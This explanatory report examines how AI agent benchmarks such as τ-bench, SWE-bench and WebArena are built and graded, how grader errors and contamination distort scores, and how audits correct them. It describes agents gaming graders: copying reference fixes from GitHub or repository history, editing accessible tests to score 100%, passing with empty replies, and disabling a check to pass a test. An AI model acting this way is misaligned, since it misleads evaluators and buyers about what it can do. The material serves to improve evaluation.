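# How the design and grading of AI benchmarks affect budgets, regulation and roadmaps, and what checklists and disclosure can correct

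## What an agent benchmark measures and how its score is produced

An AI benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. The simplest kind is a list of prompts and expected answers, which is roughly how Aspen Digital defines the term in a 2025 primer for policymakers. Its score is the share of the system's answers that match the expected ones. An *agentic benchmark* gives an AI system a task that takes several steps, such as repairing a bug in a software project or rebooking a customer's flight. The system uses tools in an environment that its actions change, and it is graded on the result. The system taking the test is an *agent*, which consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. That software is called the *scaffold*.

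A multiple-choice test is much simpler than an agent benchmark because there is no dispute about which option the model picked. One example is MMLU, a large set of exam questions that was once a standard measure of professional knowledge. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to each candidate letter and scores the model on that, without having it write an answer. Question-and-answer tests can still mislead because answer keys contain mistakes. Aspen Digital cites a finding that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of graduate-level questions, had wrong or unsupportable answers.

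An agent may produce a changed database, a folder of files or a piece of code, and two competent agents may produce different results for the same task. Somebody therefore has to write a *grader*, a procedure for deciding which results count as finished work. The grader may be a set of software tests, a text match, a check on the state of a database, or another language model acting as judge.

### One task, from instruction to headline

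*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an invented shop and an invented airline. One of the 115 shop tasks concerns a customer called Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief." She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both figures.

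This task instruction goes to a second language model, which plays Mei Davis. The agent learns what she wants only by talking to her. The environment is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent cannot open directly. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis cannot both return and exchange items from the same order.

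A competent agent looks up the order, finds that the bottle cost $54.04, and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64. It tells Davis both figures, asks her to confirm, and then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The model playing Davis sends a stop signal and the attempt ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, calls one such attempt a *trial*, the full record of messages and tool calls the *transcript*, and the final state of the environment the *outcome*.

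The grader then makes two checks and multiplies the results, so failing either gives zero. One check compares the final database with the single correct version that the benchmark's builders worked out in advance. The other searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Neither the phrasing of the conversation nor the number of orders the agent looked up affects the score. Grading the database makes sense because, as Anthropic points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, still grades the new banking tasks in its 2026 successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, by the updates to the backend database.

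The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the database, starts the agent, calls the grader and collects the grades. (Many people also call the scaffold a "harness", which causes confusion.) Harnesses work in much the same way across benchmarks. In the *Overview* of Harbor, a widely used framework, a task is a folder containing an instruction, an environment and a test script. When the agent has finished, the script writes a number to a file, and the framework aggregates the numbers. Starting with version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work that runs on Harbor, the harness copies the agent's files into a separate container before grading. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grader, and it lets the team regrade old trials after fixing a faulty test.

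The last step in scoring τ-bench is averaging over tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and about 35% of the airline tasks. The paper's abstract summarizes this as a success rate below 50%. That is true of the plain average of the two domains, 48%, but pooling all 165 tasks would give about 53%, because there are more than twice as many shop tasks as airline tasks. Even a small, careful benchmark requires a choice like this to produce a *headline score*, the single number that people quote in launches, sales material, policy papers and news.

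Launch pages leave out more of the detail. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. According to a note under the tables, each score is "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. The scaffold mattered more than the effort setting. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a best score of 62.7% with its standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% came with a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. At the low effort setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other.

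Both results are real, but they measure different things. A score reflects a model and a scaffold working together under particular settings. A headline that names only the model omits the scaffold and settings, which can affect the score more than a generation of model progress. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, lists scaffold design, agent reliability and sandbox configuration among the considerations that agent tests add to those of ordinary tests.

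### The two equivalences

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a grade such as the Mei Davis one. These conditions are the basis of the paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), a list of checks for benchmark builders and users.

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested.
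- *Outcome validity*: the grader gives a positive grade if and only if the agent in fact completed the task.

Each condition is an "if and only if", so it can fail in two directions. A task can contain a shortcut that lets an incapable agent succeed, or a defect that stops a capable one. A grader can pass failed work (a *false pass*) or fail completed work (a *false fail*).

In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent that returned empty responses, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of the GPT-4o agent. The database check worked as its designers intended, but an agent could pass the tasks with forbidden requests without knowing anything about airline tickets.

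The Mei Davis task can produce both false passes and false fails. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might process the return without asking her to confirm, which violates the policy but still produces the right database. An agent that told her she would save "about $54" would fail the text search, though a human supervisor might accept that answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contained a clearer false fail. The instructions for one task called for a query for PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests were written for the dialect of a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. The version 2.1 notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks.

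It is not always obvious which of the two conditions a defect violates. The Spark SQL case is a grading error if "the task" means what the instruction asked for, but an unfair task if it means what the tests required, since nobody could have worked out that requirement from the instruction. The builders rewrote the task. Such defects can be common. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton leaderboard, warns of known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

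A benchmark can satisfy both equivalences on every task and still fail to measure what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is said to measure. A perfect score in an invented shop with 50 products is some evidence about customer service in general, but repairing the grader cannot show how strong that evidence is. ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score on its own test, ARC-AGI-3, as proof of general intelligence, because the games have a narrow scope and fixed rules.

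A sound test can decay through *contamination*, which happens when a model sees the test's problems or answers during training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of each drop may be because the newer flaws were harder to exploit, and the scores alone are not enough to separate that effect from contamination.

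*Saturation* is the point at which leading systems score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts a single task as saturated when every model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. The effect on whole benchmarks appears earlier. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 12.7 points apart on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0.

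### The arithmetic of misgrading

Errors of grading have a simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the true success rate, the share of tasks that the agent really completed. Let *r* be the false-fail rate, the share of completed tasks that the grader fails, and *a* the false-pass rate, the share of failed tasks that it passes. The measured score *m* is then

m = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 40, so c = 0.40. The grader wrongly fails 5% of completed tasks (r = 0.05) and wrongly passes 20% of incomplete ones (a = 0.20), so it passes 38 of the 40 completed tasks and 12 of the 60 incomplete ones. The measured score is 0.50, ten percentage points above the true completion rate, and nearly a quarter of the passes are false.

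Even with the same grader, the distortion varies with an agent's true success rate. With these error rates, an agent that completes nothing scores 0.20 and a flawless one scores 0.95. The two kinds of error cancel at a true success rate of 0.80, so the score is too high for agents below that rate and too low for agents above it. Differences in true success also shrink by a quarter, so a 20-point improvement appears as 15 points.

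Anyone who knows r and a can run the formula backwards:

c = (m − a) / (1 − r − a)

Here that gives 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, the true value. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to recover the true prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for tests that a language model grades, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds a reporting method on it.

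In practice, evaluators don't know r and a and have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of trials that people have graded by hand. These estimates are noisy. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 60 failed trials and finds 12 false passes. The estimate of a is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.05. Changing a by one standard error in either direction gives corrected scores from 0.36 to 0.44, before counting any other source of error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, based one of its error rates for a film catalogue on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected values for that catalogue were below zero.

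The formula works only if the grader does better than chance. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the grader must pass completed work more often than failed work, so 1 − r must exceed a. As the two values approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that screened live customer transactions for faults. When such a screen reports no faults, reweighting cannot recover the true number, and only independent human checks can.

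Even with a large calibration set, r and a can't be treated as constants of the grader, because they also depend on the tasks and the agent. The judging model in the recommendation study erred on 2.3% of items in one catalogue and 21.8% in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models rests on a "judge-invariance assumption", meaning that the grader errs at the same rates on all of them.

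For agents this assumption looks doubtful. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which told the agent to reach a stated score while the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction had a higher r, because they lost marks while models that ignored it did better. The do-nothing airline agent is an extreme case for a. If an empty reply counts as a failure to do the job, that agent has c = 0, and its 38% consists entirely of false passes. A working agent that fails by changing the wrong reservation would alter the database, so it would not get those passes.

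An agent that looks for gaps in the grader raises its own a. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in training or testing without doing the intended task. A second agent might complete only 35% of tasks but be good at producing work that looks finished, so that its a is 0.40. Its measured score would be 0.59, against 0.50 for the first agent in the example, which is the better one. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 0.52 for the second agent and 0.40 for the first. The correction leaves the worse agent ahead and widens its lead from 9 points to 12.

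The formula also corrects only for grader errors. It recovers c, the rate at which an agent completed the tasks as set, so it doesn't correct for defects in the tasks, and c itself depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because the grader, the tasks and the scaffold all changed together, the increase can't be used to estimate the grader's false-fail rate.

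### The decisions at stake

Such scores inform decisions about spending, regulation and developers' own plans. Aspen Digital observes that popular benchmarks influence which research gets funded, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's notice of its 2026 draft guidance, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation should inform. The EU's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that it barely specifies them. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework and strengthened its safeguards for the release. Grading errors affect these groups differently. A false pass harms a buyer, who pays for work the agent cannot do, but a false fail is the worse mistake for someone testing whether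 a model is dangerous, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

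## How the choice and construction of tasks bias the result

A benchmark's builders pick a sample of a few hundred problems to represent an ability such as software engineering. They also write the instructions and set up the environment, and they make nearly all of these choices before any agent runs. The tasks can mislead in four ways. They may not represent the ability the benchmark is named for. They may be impossible or omit information the agent needs. They may depend on websites or software that change after release. Models may also have seen them in training, so a pass may reflect memory instead of skill.

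### Tasks that do not represent the ability

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their tasks matched the abilities they were meant to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these articles, excluded those that introduced no new benchmark, and recorded how each of the others defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

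Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their tasks only from easily obtained datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

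These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The counts also reflect only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark can be a good test even if its paper includes no argument for it. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which have had more influence than most conference papers.

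### Tasks that are wrong at release, or go wrong later

Some benchmark tasks have wrong reference answers. BIRD tests whether models can turn plain-language questions into database queries, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that errors in its reference annotations significantly distort measured accuracy.

Other tasks work at first but break later. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and its Chrome section sends them to live websites. Many of its graders check the result by looking for a particular element in the page's code. When the site's owners redesign the page, that element moves or disappears, and the grader fails an agent that completed the task. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They estimated that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.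 Thirteen tasks are 28% of the 46, so the estimate implies that UI-TARS would have passed all of the broken ones.

Coding tasks can have the same weakness. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, that fail intermittently because their tests call outside web addresses that don't always respond. Two other tasks reject even correct patches because their environments are set up inconsistently.

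### SWE-bench and its human-filtered subset

SWE-bench has had more scrutiny than perhaps any other agent benchmark. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released it in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) that the project's developers have already resolved. They resolved it with a *pull request*, a bundle of changes that contains both the fix and some tests. The benchmark uses the fix as the reference solution, or *gold patch*, and the tests to grade new solutions.

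The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests, and it has to pass every test in two sets. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place, so they check that the agent fixed the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the patch, so they check that the agent broke nothing else.

This design gave researchers thousands of real tasks without having to write any. But the developers wrote their tests to check their own fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The test required the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request, so an agent that only made the setting work would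 fail.

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its risk assessments and suspected that the benchmark's tasks made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes hiring 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. They rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or a 3. At least one developer found the issue underspecified in 38.3% of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. These and other problems eliminated 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks.

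With the best available scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase could have come from Verified having a larger share of easier tasks, so OpenAI compared scores within bands of difficulty. Scores also rose within those bands, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

SWE-bench Verified was still a narrow sample of software engineering. The developers estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 need changes to just one or two lines. OpenAI also warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen these tasks.

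### Wrong patches that passed

The screening focused on tests that were too strict. Two studies in 2025 looked for tests that were too lenient, both starting with patches that had passed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests, ran them on patches from the agents on the public leaderboard, and checked by hand wherever a patch behaved differently from the gold patch. One task was to fix a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, that couldn't handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing data. A patch from IBM's agent passed it but raised an error when only one input did.

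They found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests, as well as defects in the program that reads the test logs. Together, these faults had let 169 wrong patches pass in Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Correcting them changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on Lite. The agent in second place on Verified moved into a tie for first.

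Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had modified. When they ran all of the developers' tests on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% failed. They then generated new tests to compare the passing patches with the gold patch, and 29.6% behaved differently from it.

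A difference isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. One patch was supposed to stop the mathematics library SymPy from wrongly reporting that coordinates were imaginary. The agent switched off the check in the situation described in the issue, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The researchers estimate that the agents' reported success rates were about six percentage points too high.

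### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. It concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

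In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were *narrow*, meaning they enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The developers put part of their fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different one makes the tests crash before they start.

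In another 18.8% the tests were *wide*, checking for behaviour outside the task description. One SymPy pull request had fixed three problems with a function that finds modular roots. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed only the problem described and so failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Narrow and wide tests both reject correct work, so these flaws mainly lowered scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) correctly attributes the failures to flawed tests rather than the model's limitations, but some other papers cite the audit as though it had mainly found wrong patches getting through. The audit differs from the 2025 studies because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, which is where overly strict tests turn up, while Yu and Wang started from passes, where lenient tests turn up. Verified had both kinds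 of fault. Because of how OpenAI picked its tasks, the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362.

The audit does imply a ceiling for the whole benchmark. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 are impossible and all the others are sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure progress.

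### Evidence that models had seen the answers

The ceiling holds only if the agent has no prior information about what the tests check. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points of the score, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required adding a parameter called `edit_only` to Django, a web framework, though the issue description didn't explicitly specify it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that such a parameter had appeared around Django version 4.1.

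OpenAI then built an automated probe that gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judging model graded how much new information each reply contained, and a second check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions.

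All three models reproduced parts of some tasks from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the description and the exact change to a username rule. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published striking examples but not how often this happened overall, so the probe shows that contamination occurred but doesn't measure how much it raised scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the extent of leakage and its possible effect. They showed models the description of each Verified task one piece at a time, without access to the code, and had experts judge whether the replies contained details not yet revealed. For every model they tested, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and on more than 18% the model could recall the patch or the tests.

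They next disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise made the agents do more work but didn't lower their scores, which suggests that the disguise alone doesn't make tasks harder to solve.

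Memorised answers may not explain all of that drop. A human programmer who knows Django well also works better in Django than in a disguised copy of it, and a buyer whose staff use Django would want a model's knowledge of it to count towards the score.

Contamination can change rankings as well as raise scores, because models differ in how much existing work they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild 186 public code projects from specifications and measured how much of their code matched the originals in runs of 12 tokens. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 projects each. Eight other models didn't reach that level on any project.

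Using newer tasks only partly prevents memorisation. *BenchChecker* (2026) found strong signs of it in about 15% of the RepoBench benchmark's projects created after the tested models' training cutoffs. New projects often reuse old code. One of these projects collected Java teaching exercises, and a project with the same name and similar content had been public since 2018.

Agents don't always copy public code, however. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions to refactoring tasks with the original developers' changes and found the two too different for the agents to have recalled the changes word for word.

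### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng and colleagues designed Pro to address the known faults of its predecessor. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from private code bought from startups.

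The open-source projects all carry "copyleft" licences, which Deng and colleagues expected to deter companies from training on the code. To deal with narrow tests, people wrote a list of requirements for every task and, where relevant, named the functions the tests expect. The builders also excluded trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

Early results left the contamination question open. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the private commercial ones. The gap could be partly because the model had memorized some of the public code, and partly because the startups' code was harder. OpenAI's investigation had found some contamination in Pro, though rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

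OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later. By its count, frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The table in Deng and colleagues' paper starts higher, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%, so the size of the rise depends on which early run is the baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks.

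An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. Investigator agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

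The faults were overly strict tests, tests that covered too little of the requested feature, and underspecified or misleading instructions. Both routes were limited to the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

### How a score can exceed the ceiling

An agent that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the investigator agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model had scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 tasks that the investigator agents considered broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

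Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests have low coverage and accept incomplete fixes. The investigator agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the two ceilings to 76.7% and 75.3%, which still leaves 3.6 or 5.0 points to explain.

The rest of the excess is possible because a "broken" task is unfair but not necessarily impossible. An agent may guess an unstated name from the project's conventions, remember the fix from training, or look it up, which was easy on Pro for some time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that the public containers included each project's later history, including the fix. Removing that history cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. Several other models were unaffected because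 they hadn't been reading the history.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model also copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, only 237 of those passes remained. The loss of 114 passes is larger than the amount by which the 80.3% score exceeded either of the original ceilings, though that score may have come from a different model.

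### Did OpenAI have an interest in dropping these tests?

A developer that competes on a benchmark has a conflict of interest when it declares the benchmark broken. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news item from July 11, accuses OpenAI of a double standard for turning against Pro just after being overtaken by xAI's Grok 4.5. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction also came in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

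Ganhotra (2026) also notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can check them. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI had begun to report scores on an internal coding benchmark that outsiders can't inspect.

The record before July weakens the charge. OpenAI had already abandoned Verified, which it had helped to create, and in April it had attached a note about memorisation to its Pro score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a rival, had also found signs of memorised problems in Verified and Pro, and *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic excluded them from its headline figures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

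Other people have audited all 731 of Pro's public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's audit. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI went through the tasks to repair them.

| Audit | Method | Tasks at fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, investigator agents | Agents and a researcher, on 286 flagged tasks | 27.4% |
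| OpenAI, engineers | Five engineers per task, on the same 286 | 34.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | One person's audit of the full set | 15–24% unsolvable |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Model-assigned quality score below 80 out of 100 | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | Agent audits, 23 engineers and a final review | 66% repaired or removed |

The figures vary mostly because the auditors counted different things. The 66% includes 247 tasks whose main fault was in the grading software or the container, and many of the repairs to these tasks only stopped the software from running unrelated tests. The total is 190 tasks, or 26%, if one counts only unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's categories. That is close to the investigator agents' 27.4%, and it comes from a team that includes the benchmark's makers, who had reason to defend it.

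The repairs are better evidence than any of the percentages because they show how scores change once a fault is fixed. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac, keeping names exactly as the system returned them. They reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", and no configuration had solved the task. Once the instruction said to remove ".app", all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried on it succeeded.

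For other instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original task had to write a working solution from the new text alone before the repair was accepted. With access to GitHub blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the resulting 642 tasks (99.4%), and other frontier models solved the remaining four.

On the repaired version, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5% and the later GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%, both behind Opus 5, which suggests the faults weren't hiding a lead for OpenAI. The published results don't include Grok 4.5, so they can't be used to compare it with OpenAI's models. The faults were real, though competition may well have influenced when OpenAI spoke up about them.

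These problems also aren't limited to Scale AI's work. SWE-Gym is a similar collection of tasks used to train coding agents, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) concluded that 1,091 of its 2,265 usable tasks reject valid fixes. For each of the 1,091, the auditors had to produce an alternative fix and run the tests to confirm that they rejected it. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch, because issues and pull requests were written for people who could ask each other what they meant.

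## How success criteria and graders misjudge work

A sound task can produce a misleading score if its grader passes unfinished work or fails finished work. Graders match text, run tests, compare databases, or get a verdict from a model or a person, and each method has typical errors. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity, which is whether a grade correctly shows that the task was completed. They also measured how much some of the flaws could change a score. Their figures apply to the versions they checked, and other teams have since repaired some of the benchmarks.

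### Matching text

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. *Whole-text matching* passes only an answer identical to the reference. Its typical error is the false fail, such as rejecting "63 minutes" when the reference is "1 hour 3 minutes". Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Builders can avoid much of this by stating the format in the instruction, and Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a stated format as a real failure.

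*Partial-text matching* passes any answer that contains the reference text. It tolerates extra words, but it also accepts some wrong answers. If the reference is "refundable", the answer "The ticket is not refundable" passes, and so does a list of every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output all the data, and it passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of its shop tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6%, so most of those passes didn't depend on text matching. Text matching added only the remaining 2 and 3.6 percentage points, on tasks where the agent could copy the required text from the database.

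WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-contained copies of websites, uses both kinds of matching. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a web agent, counts 45 tasks with exact matching and 176 with partial matching. Some of the remaining tasks use a judging model or a check on the state of the site. Zhu and colleagues estimate that partial matching and the judging model together made agents look 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points better than they were. (*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same work, puts the lower end at 1.6.)

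WebArena's grader also failed correct work. *WebArena Verified*, a repaired version, audited all 812 tasks and replaced partial matching with comparisons that account for data type, so that a number or a date doesn't have to appear in one exact form. On the one agent tested, this cut false fails by about 11%. The two audits are compatible, because a grader can be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others.

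### Running tests on code

Graders of code use *unit tests*, which check individual functions, and *end-to-end tests*, which simulate everything a user would do. Tests can miss bugs and reject valid fixes, as SWE-bench's did. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the tests by hand and measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Even tests with high coverage may not check for the right behaviour.

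Good tests are also unreliable if the agent can change them. Experts had verified the end-to-end tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, but the tests were kept where the agent could alter them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could therefore score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Their finding doesn't show that any published SWE-Lancer score was inflated. The tests also had fixed time limits, so correct work could fail on a slow machine.

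The finding applies to the 2025 version of SWE-Lancer. The general remedy is to prevent the agent from accessing the tests until it has finished, as Terminal-Bench now does by grading in a separate container.

### Testing with random inputs

In KernelBench, agents write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor, which are graded by *fuzz testing*. The grader generates random inputs, runs both the agent's kernel and a trusted reference program on them, and compares the outputs. Nobody has to write an answer key, but the method can only find bugs that the random inputs happen to trigger, so its typical error is to pass a faulty kernel.

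The inputs in KernelBench are tensors, which are grids of numbers. The grader varied the numbers but not the tensors' shape or arrangement in memory. One kernel that passed would have read meaningless values from memory if the tensor had been smaller than the number of parallel threads working on it.

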